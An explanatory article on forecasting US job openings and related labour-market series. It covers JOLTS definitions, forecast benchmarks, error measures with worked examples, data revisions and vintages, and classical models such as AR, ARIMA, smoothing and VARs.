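# Machine-learning and econometric forecasts of job openings and other labour-market series

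## Job openings data and what a forecast comparison measures

Job openings, also called vacancies, are the positions that employers are trying to fill on a given day. Economists use them as a measure of labour demand. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official count from its monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Economists forecast this series, and related ones such as unemployment, with two kinds of models. Classical time-series models predict a series from its own past with a short, usually linear equation. Machine-learning models, such as neural networks and averages of many decision trees, are much more flexible and can use dozens of other indicators at once.

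Published comparisons of machine-learning and econometric forecasts give conflicting results. Kim (2025), in *Forecasting Labor Demand*, forecast US job openings with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Kim reported an average error less than half that of ARIMA, a standard linear model based on a series' past values and past errors. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, tested ten machine-learning configurations and two forecasting libraries on the US unemployment rate and found no model that reliably beat a no-change forecast, which assumes the rate will stay at its last value.

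Both results can be right because they concern different series, years and benchmarks. The benchmarks for Kim's network were ARIMA and three other classical models, while the benchmark for the models in Gogas's test was a forecast that needs no fitting.

### What counts as a job opening

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) defines a job as open only if a specific position exists and there is work for it, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment. Recruiting through networking or word of mouth counts, even without an advertisement. The definition excludes positions open only to internal transfers or to workers recalled from layoff, positions filled by someone who has not yet started, and positions meant for agency staff or contractors.

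The figure is a stock, a snapshot of the last business day of the month, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Hires and separations, the other main JOLTS series, are flows that cover the whole month. A vacancy that opens on the 3rd and closes on the 20th therefore never enters the openings count, although the resulting hire enters the hires count. The BLS publishes openings both as a level, in thousands, and as a rate:

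$$\text{openings rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{openings}}{\text{employment} + \text{openings}}$$

The BLS samples about 21,000 business and government establishments, choosing them at random within groups defined by ownership, region, industry and size. It draws them mainly from a register of establishments that covers about 95% of nonfarm payroll jobs. Participation is voluntary. BLS staff enrol each establishment by telephone, interview it for several months, and then move it to a web form where they can. The agency scales the answers to the employment total from its much larger payroll survey, adds a model-based estimate for businesses too new to be in the sample, and removes the regular seasonal pattern.

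The headline number of job openings is an estimate that depends partly on modelling, and a forecaster who uses the seasonally adjusted version has little seasonality left to exploit. The estimate also has sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) for October described openings as "little changed", although the published total had risen by 214,000 in a month. Part of every forecast error on this series is therefore noise in the target, which a better model cannot remove.

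### The series since 2000

The monthly job openings series begins in December 2000, so October 2026 is its 311th value. The series is short for machine learning, and two episodes of sharp change dominate it. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Job openings and unemployment levels, 2000–2026*, openings started at 5.1 million, fell to 2.2 million in July 2009, then climbed for almost a decade to 7.6 million in November 2018. They dropped from 7.0 million in February 2020 to 4.6 million in April, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, then rose to a peak of 12.3 million in March 2022.

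Job openings had not exceeded 7.6 million in any month before 2021, so a model fitted to data up to the end of 2020 had no examples near the level they reached over the next fifteen months.

The long decline in openings after the peak ended in December 2025 at about 6.5 million, the lowest since September 2020 according to Reuters' *US job openings drop to more than five-year low in December* (2026). Openings have since recovered unevenly, reaching 7.739 million in October 2026, up from 7.525 million in September and the highest since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Irwin's *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* (2026) charts the openings rate at 7.5% at the peak, 4.0% in December 2025 and 4.6% in October 2026. Over the ten months to October 2026, openings rose or fell by an average of about 300,000 a month, so a forecaster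 who simply repeated the previous month's figure would have missed by that much on average.

### Related series

Few studies forecast JOLTS openings directly, so some of the evidence must come from related series. The euro area job vacancy rate is the closest in concept. It is quarterly and, like the JOLTS openings rate, measures vacancies as a share of all posts, filled and unfilled. Before JOLTS, US economists relied on the help-wanted index, which the Conference Board, a business research group, compiled from newspaper job advertisements.

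Online job postings are the modern equivalent of that index. They are available much sooner than survey data, but they are a different count, because a posting does not have to meet the three JOLTS conditions. Revelio Labs' *Job Openings* (2026) put active US postings at about 17.5 million in March 2026, roughly two and a half times the JOLTS figure for the same month. A model that forecasts postings accurately may therefore be less accurate on the official series.

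The remaining two series are the unemployment rate (the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for it) and payroll employment (the number of jobs on employers' payrolls). Both have much longer histories than JOLTS. Gogas had 933 monthly values of US unemployment, from January 1948 to September 2025, three times as many as JOLTS has.

### Origin, horizon and benchmark

Every forecast has an origin, the date on which someone makes it, and a horizon, the number of periods it looks ahead. Write $y_t$ for openings in month $t$ and $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ for the forecast of month $t+h$ made with data up to month $t$. The no-change forecast, also called the random walk, is then

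$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_t$$

at every horizon. This is the form in which *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of US inflation forecasts, applies it. A benchmark is the simpler forecast that a new model has to beat, and no-change is the simplest one in common use. A more demanding choice is often an autoregressive (AR) model, which predicts a series linearly from its own past values.

Publication delays complicate the counting of forecast horizons. The BLS released the October 2026 figure on 1 December and scheduled November's for 5 January 2027. On the afternoon of 1 December, a forecaster's last known value was October's, so a one-month-ahead forecast was for the last business day of November, which had already passed. Economists call such an estimate a nowcast, meaning a figure for the current or just-ended period made before the official release. A JOLTS forecast at the shortest horizon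 is always close to a nowcast, and other data about the target month, such as online postings, may already be available.

The ranking of forecasting methods can change with the horizon, so a claim that one method forecasts better is incomplete without a stated horizon. In a test on Canadian inflation, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) reports that ARIMA was significantly more accurate than every machine-learning model at one month ahead, but that the order reversed as the horizon lengthened.

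Users of labour-market forecasts need quite different ones. Financial markets care mostly about the next release, and news agencies poll economists beforehand. The record of those polls is modest:

- For January 2026, economists expected 6.70 million openings and the BLS first published 6.946 million, according to Reuters' *US job openings rise in January, but hiring tepid* (2026).
- For April, they expected 6.8 million and the first figure was 7.6 million, as Fortune (2026) reported.
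- For October, they expected fewer than 7.45 million against a published 7.7 million, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

Repeating the previous month's figure would have been more accurate than the economists' forecasts in April and October, but less accurate in January. Three releases are weak evidence, especially since large surprises get more press than small ones. Still, the no-change forecast is clearly a serious benchmark.

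Central banks need forecasts that look several quarters ahead. Federal Reserve officials, for example, watch the number of vacancies per unemployed worker, which the Daily Herald gave as 2 to 1 at its 2022 peak and about 1 to 1 in the spring of 2026, and they need to know where it is heading as well as where it stood last month. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) scores unemployment forecasts, including those from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters, at one, two and four quarters. *MACROCAST* (2026), which introduces a large forecasting network trained on many series, tests forecasts of unemployment and payroll employment at horizons from zero to twelve months. Kim also lists early warning of downturns and the planning of workforce training among the uses of openings forecasts, and training programmes take so long to set up that a forecast for next month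 is of little help in planning them.

### Training period and test period

To test how well a model forecasts, a researcher splits the data by date. The researcher uses the earlier months, called the training period, to fit the model and choose its settings, and uses the later months, called the test period, only for scoring. Gogas, for example, tuned and selected models on unemployment data up to early 2010 and scored them on 185 monthly forecast origins from April 2010 to August 2025.

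Some researchers fit a model once, at the end of the training period. Others refit it at each new forecast origin as data accumulate, as *Forecasting in the Fog* does with its autoregressive model. Refitting is closer to what a working forecaster would do, and it lets a model adapt after a break such as the pandemic.

A 70/30 split of 311 months of job openings data leaves about 218 months for training and 93 for testing. Those 93 months contain fewer than eight non-overlapping twelve-month periods, so they provide much less evidence about twelve-month forecasts than 93 independent observations would.

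### Measuring the error

The error of a single forecast is the actual value minus the forecast. For $n$ forecasts at the same horizon, with errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the root mean squared error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

It comes in the units of the series: thousands of openings for JOLTS, percentage points for the unemployment rate. To compare models across series, researchers divide by the benchmark's error over the same months and at the same horizon:

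$$\text{relative RMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE of the model}}{\text{RMSE of the benchmark}}$$

A value of 0.90 means an RMSE 10% lower than the benchmark's, and a value above 1 means that the benchmark did better. The mean absolute percentage error expresses each miss as a share of the actual value $y_i$:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_i}{y_i}\right|$$

The table shows the arithmetic for three recent months, comparing one-month-ahead forecasts from the no-change rule with those from another trivial rule, the average of the last two known months. All numbers are in thousands. The levels come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*, except for May, which comes from FRED's *Job Openings* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's data service. The September level is as revised on 1 December.

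| Month in 2026 | Openings | No-change forecast | Error | Two-month average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 7,335 | 7,182 | 153 | 7,359.5 | −24.5 |
| August | 7,190 | 7,335 | −145 | 7,258.5 | −68.5 |
| September | 7,525 | 7,190 | 335 | 7,262.5 | 262.5 |

The squared errors of the no-change forecast are 23,409, 21,025 and 112,225. Their mean is about 52,220, and the square root of that mean gives an RMSE of 228.5 thousand openings. The two-month average has an RMSE of 157.3 thousand, so its relative RMSE is 157.3 / 228.5, or 0.69. Its MAPE is 1.6%, compared with 2.9% for the no-change forecast. Some software returns MAPE as a fraction, so these results would appear as 0.016 and 0.029.

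Without October, the two-month average's error is 31% below the benchmark's. In October, openings rose to 7,739, which the no-change forecast missed by 214 and the two-month average by 381.5. Over all four months, the two-month average has a relative RMSE of 1.04, slightly worse than the benchmark, but its MAPE is still lower, at 2.4% against 2.8%. The two measures rank the forecasts differently because RMSE squares the errors, which gives the large October miss much more weight. RMSE suits a user for whom one large error is worse than several small ones.

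MAPE also has a weakness when the target is the monthly change in openings instead of the level, because the percentage error can be very large when the change is close to zero. Openings rose by only 1,000 between September and October 2025, according to revised Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. A forecast that missed that change by 100,000 would have been good by the usual standards of the series, but its percentage error would have been 10,000%.

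Relative RMSE depends just as heavily on its denominator. *MACROCAST* uses the RMSE of an autoregressive model, whereas Gogas uses that of a no-change forecast, so a ratio of 0.95 does not represent the same improvement in both. Errors also grow with the horizon. In Gogas's test, the no-change forecast of unemployment had an RMSE of 0.82 percentage points at one month and 2.00 at twelve.

In one respect, the worked example makes both rules look better than they should, because it uses figures as they stood in December 2026. A forecaster predicting August's openings in early September had the first published figure for July, 7,271 thousand, which was later revised to 7,335 thousand.

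## Assembling the data as they stood on the forecast date

The BLS revises its figure for a month's job openings at least twice after first publishing it, and a forecaster can use only the figures that exist on the forecast date. A vintage is a series as it stood on a given date. A real-time test gives each model the vintage that existed on each forecast date. A pseudo-real-time test also forecasts each period from earlier ones, but it uses today's revised figures throughout, which is much less work. A forecasting study of the euro area vacancy rate, for example, used only the latest vintage.

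### How a published figure changes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects survey responses for each month over 11 to 17 business days before its first estimate, and over about 45 days in all. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put September's job openings at 7,523 thousand on 3 November 2026. On 1 December the bureau revised the figure to 7,525 thousand, EconoTimes reported.

Between the first estimate and the second, more employers answer or correct their earlier answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also recalculates the seasonal factors every month from all the data up to the newest month, according to its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. October's answers can therefore change September's seasonally adjusted figure even if no September answer changes.

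A revision of 2,000 is unusually small. The BLS raised its September figure for hires by 67,000 at the same time. A month earlier it had raised August's openings by 111,000, and it had cut June's by 177,000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026*, 2026). From May to September 2026, the average size of the next-month revision was 82,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, describes the second estimate as final. It is final only until the following March, when the BLS publishes January's data and revises the previous five years. The annual revision works as follows:

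1. The BLS corrects its payroll survey to match a nearly complete count of jobs, which comes mostly from unemployment insurance records.
2. It scales the employment totals behind JOLTS to the corrected payroll figures and applies the same ratios to openings, hires and separations. If the employment total for a group of establishments falls by 1%, so do its openings.
3. It re-estimates the seasonal factors for all five years.

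Hires minus separations should equal the change in employment, so the BLS also adjusts the JOLTS flows each month to agree with the payroll survey. It repeats this adjustment, called alignment, in the annual revision because new seasonal factors change the result.

In the annual revision of March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered job openings for eleven of the twelve months of 2025. The average change across all twelve months was −245,000. The September figure fell the most, from 7,658,000 to 7,169,000. The average absolute revision for 2025 was 3.4%, compared with 2.2% for 2020–2024. The revision also reversed the direction of some monthly changes. For example, a rise of 19,000 in August 2025 became a fall of 170,000.

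Such revisions are similar in size to the forecast errors that researchers want to compare, like the no-change forecast's RMSE of 228,500 in the earlier three-month example.

### Sampling error and falling response

Even a fully revised figure is an estimate from a sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median standard errors for 2025 by industry and census region* lists a standard error of 214,418 for total openings. The agency multiplies the standard error by 1.645 to get a 90% confidence interval, according to its *Reliability of JOLTS Estimates*. The margin is about 353,000 on either side, so the interval for October 2026 runs from roughly 7.39 million to 8.09 million.

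The BLS's standard error sets a rough lower limit on forecast errors. If it is right, even a forecaster who knew the true number of openings every month would miss the published number by an RMSE of about 214,000. That figure is a median over five years that include the 2022 peak, so the limit may be somewhat lower now. Still, a model that claims a one-month RMSE far below 200,000 on this series is worth checking.

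Monthly changes in job openings are noisier than levels because they combine the errors of two months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts a monthly change as significant at the 90% level only if it reaches 517,000. Of the changes it first published for January to October 2026, only April's rise of 731,000 was large enough (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job openings estimated rate and level changes between March 2026 and April*, 2026).

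In June 2013, the threshold was 208,000, about 5% of openings. In 2026 it is about 7%. A model trained on the earlier years of JOLTS therefore learns from cleaner data than it is tested on.

Fewer responses are one likely reason. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, between 7,071 and 8,731 of the roughly 21,000 sampled establishments (34% to 42%) reported their number of openings each month from June 2021 to March 2022. The agency's published response rates differ slightly because it excludes ineligible establishments from the denominator. In March 2026 it added monthly response rates going back to 2015 to its public database, with separate rates for the first and second estimates (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database*, 2026).

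Low response widens the sampling error and can also bias the estimates. If employers with many vacancies are more likely to answer than others, the published level of openings is too high, and the bias can change as response falls. Forecasters can't remove this bias by choosing a different vintage of the data. The BLS found no sign that double counting caused the 2021–22 surge in openings, but it says the link between falling response and higher openings rates needs more research.

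### Building a dataset by vintage

A researcher can rebuild past vintages of the data from two archives. The BLS keeps its old news releases, each of which gives figures for the new month and revised figures for the previous one. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs ALFRED, which stores economic data as they stood on specific past dates. The bank links to ALFRED from its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* page.

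The usual layout is a table with one row for each month of the series and one column for each release. For the four latest JOLTS releases it looks like this, in thousands of openings:

| Month in 2026 | Release of July data (1 September) | Release of August data | Release of September data (3 November) | Release of October data (1 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 7,182 | 7,182 | 7,182 | 7,182 |
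| July | 7,271 | 7,335 | 7,335 | 7,335 |
| August | – | 7,079 | 7,190 | 7,190 |
| September | – | – | 7,523 | 7,525 |
| October | – | – | – | 7,739 |

Each column is a vintage. Write $y_t^{(v)}$ for the value of month $t$ in vintage $v$. A real-time forecast is then a function of one column only:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h}^{(v)} = f\left(y_1^{(v)}, \dots, y_t^{(v)}\right)$$

The researcher fits the model to that column, makes the forecast, moves one column to the right and repeats. The bottom entries of the columns (7,271, 7,079, 7,523 and 7,739) are the first releases. Researchers often join these into one series as a shortcut, but a model fitted to that series uses a history that no forecaster had, because each release also revises the month before.

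Copies of official data on other websites can be worse. The data site Equibles listed June 2026 openings at 7,359 thousand, the first-release value, but still listed May at 7,594 thousand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut the May figure by 57,000 in the release that introduced June, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey June 2026* (2026). Equibles did show the revised value for January, so its series matches no single vintage.

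The earlier comparison of two simple rules can now use the figures forecasters had at the time. For July, August and September 2026, the no-change rule would have given 7,359, 7,271 and 7,079. Averaging the last two known months would have given 7,448, 7,226.5 and 7,207.

| Data given to the rules | Data used for scoring | No-change RMSE | Two-month average RMSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
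| Revised | Revised | 228.5 | 157.3 | 0.69 |
| Real-time | Revised | 262.1 | 196.0 | 0.75 |
| Real-time | First release | 283.9 | 225.8 | 0.80 |

Both rules do worse on real-time data, and the average's advantage over no-change shrinks from 31% to 20%. Three months is too short a period to tell much about which rule is better, but the comparison shows how much of an apparent advantage can depend on the data vintage.

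### What a forecaster knew on 2 April 2026

Most machine-learning models use other series as predictors, and these come out on different dates. The most recent rows of the dataset therefore have values in some columns but not in others.

Suppose that on the afternoon of 2 April 2026 a forecaster wanted to estimate job openings on 31 March. The following data existed:

| Series | Latest month | State of the figures |
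|---|---|---|
| Online job postings from Revelio Labs | March | Published that day |
| JOLTS job openings | February | Preliminary, published on 31 March; January revised once; 2021–2025 as revised on 13 March |
| Payroll employment | February | First estimate, published on 6 March; January at its second estimate, December at its third |
| Unemployment rate | February | Published on 6 March |

The BLS published the March openings figure only on 5 May, after the March postings were available. A forecaster can estimate March openings by relating each past month's openings to the same month's postings and applying that relation to the March postings. Cutting every series at February, the last month they have in common, would discard the only information about March. In a fair test, the postings data extend one month past the JOLTS data at every forecast origin.

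The postings would have helped only a little. Revelio Labs showed that postings fell by 0.6% in March, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) later reported in *Job openings estimated rate and level changes between February 2026 and March* (2026) that openings fell by 56,000, or 0.8%. But postings had also fallen by 0.6% in February, when openings fell by 358,000, or almost 5%, according to the BLS's *Job openings estimated rate and level changes between January 2026 and February* (2026).

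Predictors also need to come from the vintage available on the forecast date. Payroll employment is an obvious input for a model of job openings, and estimates of its growth in 2025 fell sharply in early 2026. The 9 January vintage showed 584,000 jobs added during 2025, the 11 February vintage 181,000 and the 6 March vintage 116,000, according to nteract's *The revision desk* (2026). If a model were tested on today's data with a forecast origin in mid-January 2026, it would use evidence of labour-market weakness that nobody had at the time.

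Most of that drop came from the annual correction. Monthly payroll revisions have a simpler cause, which is that many employers report late. In 2024, on average 60.4% of participating employers had reported by the first estimate, 89% by the second and 90.9% by the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. The second estimate is therefore much more complete than the first, while the third adds little.

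### The gap left by the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days and left gaps in these archives. The BLS furloughed its data collectors and never published September's JOLTS figures separately (Fortune, 2025). It released them with October's figures on 9 December, a week after October's were due.

On 8 December, the latest published figure for job openings was still August's. A one-month-ahead forecast was therefore for September, which had ended ten weeks earlier, and a three-month-ahead forecast was for November. Code that assumes the normal publication delay would give the models two months of data that had not yet been published.

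The first October figure was also less reliable than usual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) put openings at 7.7 million, unchanged from September. In the next release, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey November 2025*, the BLS cut the October figure by 221,000 and said the revision was larger than normal because it had suspended alignment for the preliminary October data. The annual revision in March lowered it by another 279,000. The estimated change from September to October went from +12,000 to −209,000 and then to +1,000.

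The November figure fell by 218,000 at its first revision, and the BLS mentioned no suspended procedure that time, so the shutdown alone does not explain the large revisions in this period. The federal data also had a timing problem. Many federal workers who had accepted a deferred resignation offer left the payroll on the last day of a month, after the payroll survey's reference period, so JOLTS and the payroll survey recorded their departures in different months. The BLS added a special alignment step for the federal government from September 2025 to January 2026.

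Other series have gaps that no later release filled. The Labor Department could not calculate an unemployment rate for October 2025. Payroll employment has an October value but no first estimate, because the BLS labelled the figure a second preliminary estimate when it first published it on 16 December.

Many models, including neural networks that read a sequence step by step, cannot run with a missing month, so researchers have to fill it. If they fill October's unemployment rate with the average of September's and November's, any forecast dated before 16 December will use future information, because the Labor Department did not release November's rate until then. Carrying September's rate forward is cruder, but it uses only what forecasters knew.

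### Which figure to score against

A researcher with a complete set of vintages still has to decide which version of the outcome counts as the actual value. Financial markets react to the first release, so a forecast for traders should be scored against that release. A central bank cares more about the true state of the labour market, and the revised figure is probably closer to it.

Another advantage of first releases is that they are all the same age. The latest vintage mixes figures of different ages. In December 2026, its October value is a first estimate, while its 2021 values have been through several annual revisions. The forecast errors for recent months will change again in March 2027, and two researchers who download the same months a year apart can get different results from identical forecasts. A compromise is to score the forecasts for every month against estimates of the same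 age, such as the second estimate.

Scoring forecasts against the revised figure instead of the first published one can reverse their ranking. On 12 March 2026, the day before the annual revision, the latest JOLTS figures were for December 2025. Two possible forecasts of January's openings from the data available that day were the average of the last three months and the average of the last twelve. The BLS first put January at 6,946 thousand and later revised it to 7,240 thousand.

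| Rule | Forecast | Error against first release | Error against revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average | 6,973 | −27 | 267 |
| Twelve-month average | 7,326.5 | −380.5 | −86.5 |

The three-month average nearly matches the first release, while the twelve-month average is much closer to the revised figure. If the twelve-month average had been calculated from the 2025 figures as revised in March, it would have been 7,082, and its error against the revised January figure would have grown from 86.5 to 158. Pseudo-real-time tests can therefore make a rule look worse than it was, as well as better.

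*Forecasting Unemployment in Russia Using Machine Learning Methods* is a rare labour-market study that takes data revisions into account when it evaluates models. It tested random forests, gradient boosting, elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients) and several neural networks, with search queries and news indices among the predictors. At one month ahead, recurrent networks, including LSTMs, had a mean absolute error of 0.12 percentage points of the unemployment rate, 65% below that of a structural model. Modified gradient boosting had an error of 0.14 points, 56% below the structural model's. Taking revisions into account further lowered the RMSE of the machine-learning models.

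That last result suggests that real-time data do not always make forecasts look worse. It supports the use of vintages but is weaker evidence for machine learning. The percentages imply that the structural model missed by about a third of a percentage point, and networks that improve greatly on that model might still not beat a no-change forecast.

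## Setting the classical benchmarks

A weak benchmark can make almost any model look good. A careful comparison therefore includes several benchmarks, from a rule with no parameters to estimate to linear models that use the same data as the machine-learning model.

### Extending the last value

The no-change forecast assumes that the expected future change is zero. A variant adds drift, the average monthly change since the start of the series:

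$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_t + h\,\frac{y_t - y_1}{t-1}$$

The drift method extends the straight line between the first and last observations. US job openings rose from 5.1 million in December 2000 to 7.739 million in October 2026, about 8,500 a month, so drift adds only 0.1 million to a twelve-month forecast. If the sample started at the March 2022 peak, the drift would be a fall of 83,000 a month, and the forecast for October 2027 would be 1.1 million lower than with the full sample. Drift suits a series with a steady trend, such as payroll employment, better than it suits openings.

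### Autoregressive and ARIMA models

An autoregressive model with $p$ lags, or AR($p$), is

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the part that the past does not predict. It assumes that the coefficients are stable and, in its usual form, that the series returns to a fixed mean.

Researchers often choose $p$ with an information criterion, which rewards fit and charges for each coefficient. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) is

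$$\text{BIC} = n \ln \hat{\sigma}^2 + k \ln n$$

for $n$ observations, $k$ coefficients and a residual variance of $\hat{\sigma}^2$, and the lowest value wins. With about 310 months of data, an extra lag has to cut the residual variance by about 1.8% to earn its place. The Akaike criterion charges 2 per coefficient instead of $\ln n$, so a cut of 0.6% is enough.

There are two ways to forecast several months ahead. The iterated method forecasts one month ahead, feeds the result back into the equation and repeats. The direct method regresses $y_{t+h}$ on the values known at $t$, with a separate equation for each horizon $h$. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) uses the direct method for its AR benchmark because it is standard practice in machine learning. The paper cites earlier evidence that the direct method is slightly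 more accurate on the whole, though not for every series or period.

ARIMA models work with changes and also use past errors. With one difference, one lag and one past error, the equation is

$$\Delta y_t = c + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

where $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. The level can now wander anywhere, and only the changes have a stable mean. Setting $c$, $\phi$ and $\theta$ to zero gives the no-change forecast, and keeping only $c$ gives no-change with drift.

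The seasonal form also compares each month with the same month a year earlier. A common version is

$$(1-L)(1-L^{12})\,y_t = (1+\theta L)(1+\Theta L^{12})\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $L$ shifts a series back by one month. To forecast November, this model takes October's value, adds the change from October to November of the previous year, and corrects for past errors. That works well if the same change recurs every year. But the headline openings series is seasonally adjusted, so last year's change is mostly noise. At best the model estimates that its seasonal part should cancel out, and it spends data on learning this. On unadjusted figures the position is reversed: a seasonal model is a serious benchmark and no-change is a poor one.

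### Exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing replaces the last value with a weighted average in which older months count for less and less. The smoothed level is $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, and it serves as the forecast at every horizon. Holt–Winters smoothing adds a trend $b_t$ and a seasonal term $g_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= \alpha (y_t - g_{t-12}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) \\
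b_t &= \beta (\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\, b_{t-1} \\
g_t &= \gamma (y_t - \ell_t) + (1-\gamma)\, g_{t-12}
\end{aligned}$$

For horizons of up to twelve months, the forecast is $\ell_t + h b_t + g_{t+h-12}$. The method assumes that the latest trend will continue, which is risky for openings. They rose by about 335,000 a month between April 2020 and March 2022, and extending a trend of that size for a year from the peak would have given a forecast of more than 16 million openings just as the long decline began.

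There is a stronger case for simple smoothing as a benchmark. In *Forecasting*, a broad review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) describe exponential smoothing and other simple methods as robust and less prone to overfitting than complex ones. Sampling error in JOLTS is another reason to use smoothing. If true openings follow a random walk and the survey adds independent noise, the best linear forecast is a smoothed level, whereas the no-change forecast carries the last month's sampling error forward in full.

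### Why no-change is hard to beat

An AR(1) model with mean $\mu$ has a simple forecast at any horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \mu + \phi^h (y_t - \mu)$$

The forecast starts from the last value, and its gap from the mean shrinks by the factor $\phi$ every month. The values used here, $\phi = 0.98$ and $\mu = 6.0$ million, are illustrative, not estimated. October's 7.739 million is 1.739 million above that mean. After one month 98% of the gap is left, and after twelve months $0.98^{12}$, or 78.5%, is left. The table compares the results with those of other rules, in millions of openings.

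| Rule | November 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 7.739 | 7.739 |
| No-change with drift since December 2000 | 7.748 | 7.841 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.98, mean 6.0 | 7.704 | 7.365 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.95, mean 6.0 | 7.652 | 6.940 |
| Simple smoothing, α = 0.5, started at June's level | 7.557 | 7.557 |

One month ahead, the first AR(1) forecast differs from the no-change forecast by 35,000 openings, far less than the sampling error. Twelve months ahead, the difference is 374,000, and lowering the coefficient from 0.98 to 0.95 more than doubles it.

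Even a forecaster who knew the true coefficient and mean would gain little at short horizons. If the series really follows an AR(1), the ratio of the best forecast's RMSE to that of no-change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\phi^h}{2}}$$

With $\phi = 0.98$, this ratio is 0.995 at one month and 0.945 at twelve months, so the largest possible gains from the series' own past are 0.5% and 5.5%.

A real forecaster has to estimate both numbers, and errors in those estimates can easily make the forecasts more than 0.5% less accurate. The mean is especially uncertain because, in a series this persistent, 311 months of data estimate it only about as precisely as three independent observations would. If the mean also shifts, as it may have done in 2021, an AR model's forecasts keep reverting towards the old mean, while the no-change forecast adjusts as soon as the new figure is published.

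If a machine-learning model beats the no-change forecast by a wide margin at one month, therefore, either it is using information outside this simple description, such as predictable changes or data from other series, or the test is flawed.

### Linear models with several series

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, each from the past of all of them. If $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the list of their values in month $t$, then

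$$\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{c} + A_1 \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \dots + A_p \mathbf{y}_{t-p} + \mathbf{u}_t$$

With 20 series and four lags, each equation has 81 coefficients, far too many to estimate well from about 300 months of data. Bayesian shrinkage pulls them towards plausible values chosen beforehand. The usual choice, the Minnesota prior, pulls each series towards a random walk. It shrinks the coefficient on a series' own first lag towards one and those on all other lags towards zero, more strongly for more distant lags. At full strength, the model reduces to a no-change forecast, possibly with drift. With weaker shrinkage, the data have more influence on the forecast.

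This kind of VAR is close to machine learning. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that some of their ridge regressions, which penalise large coefficients, resemble a direct-forecast version of it.

A factor model deals with the excess of predictors by compressing them first. Many economic series rise and fall together, so a few common factors $F_t$ can stand in for a large set $X_t$:

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + u_t, \qquad y_{t+h} = c + \sum_{j=0}^{p} \rho_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=0}^{q} \beta_j' F_{t-j} + e_{t+h}$$

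Researchers usually estimate the factors in a factor model by principal components, the weighted averages of the predictors that capture most of their joint variation. The model assumes that these few averages contain all the predictors' information about the target. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested the model on five macroeconomic series over almost 40 years. Three penalised regressions common in machine learning, the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, did not improve on it. The factor model is therefore a demanding benchmark for any model with many inputs.

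Mixed-frequency models handle quarterly targets with monthly predictors. Consolo, Foroni and colleagues, in *Forecasting the euro area job vacancy rate with earnings calls data*, use two kinds. Their mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression predicts the quarterly vacancy rate from its own past and a weighted sum of six monthly values of an indicator. The weight on the value $k$ months back is

$$c(k;\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2)}{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\exp(\theta_1 i + \theta_2 i^2)}$$

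so two parameters determine all six weights. Their mixed-frequency Bayesian VAR runs at a monthly pace and treats the monthly vacancy rate as unobserved. It infers values whose three-month average matches each published quarter, and it uses a Minnesota prior. Both models can update a forecast in the middle of a quarter, when an ordinary quarterly AR model has nothing new to work with.

### A benchmark built on worker flows

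For unemployment, economists have a benchmark that comes from the arithmetic of the labour market. Let $s$ be the monthly rate at which employed people become unemployed and $f$ the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. If both stay constant, the unemployment rate $u$ heads towards

$$u^* = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

at which inflows and outflows balance. Each month it closes a fixed share of the gap:

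$$u_{t+1} = \beta u^* + (1-\beta)\,u_t, \qquad \beta = 1 - e^{-(s+f)}$$

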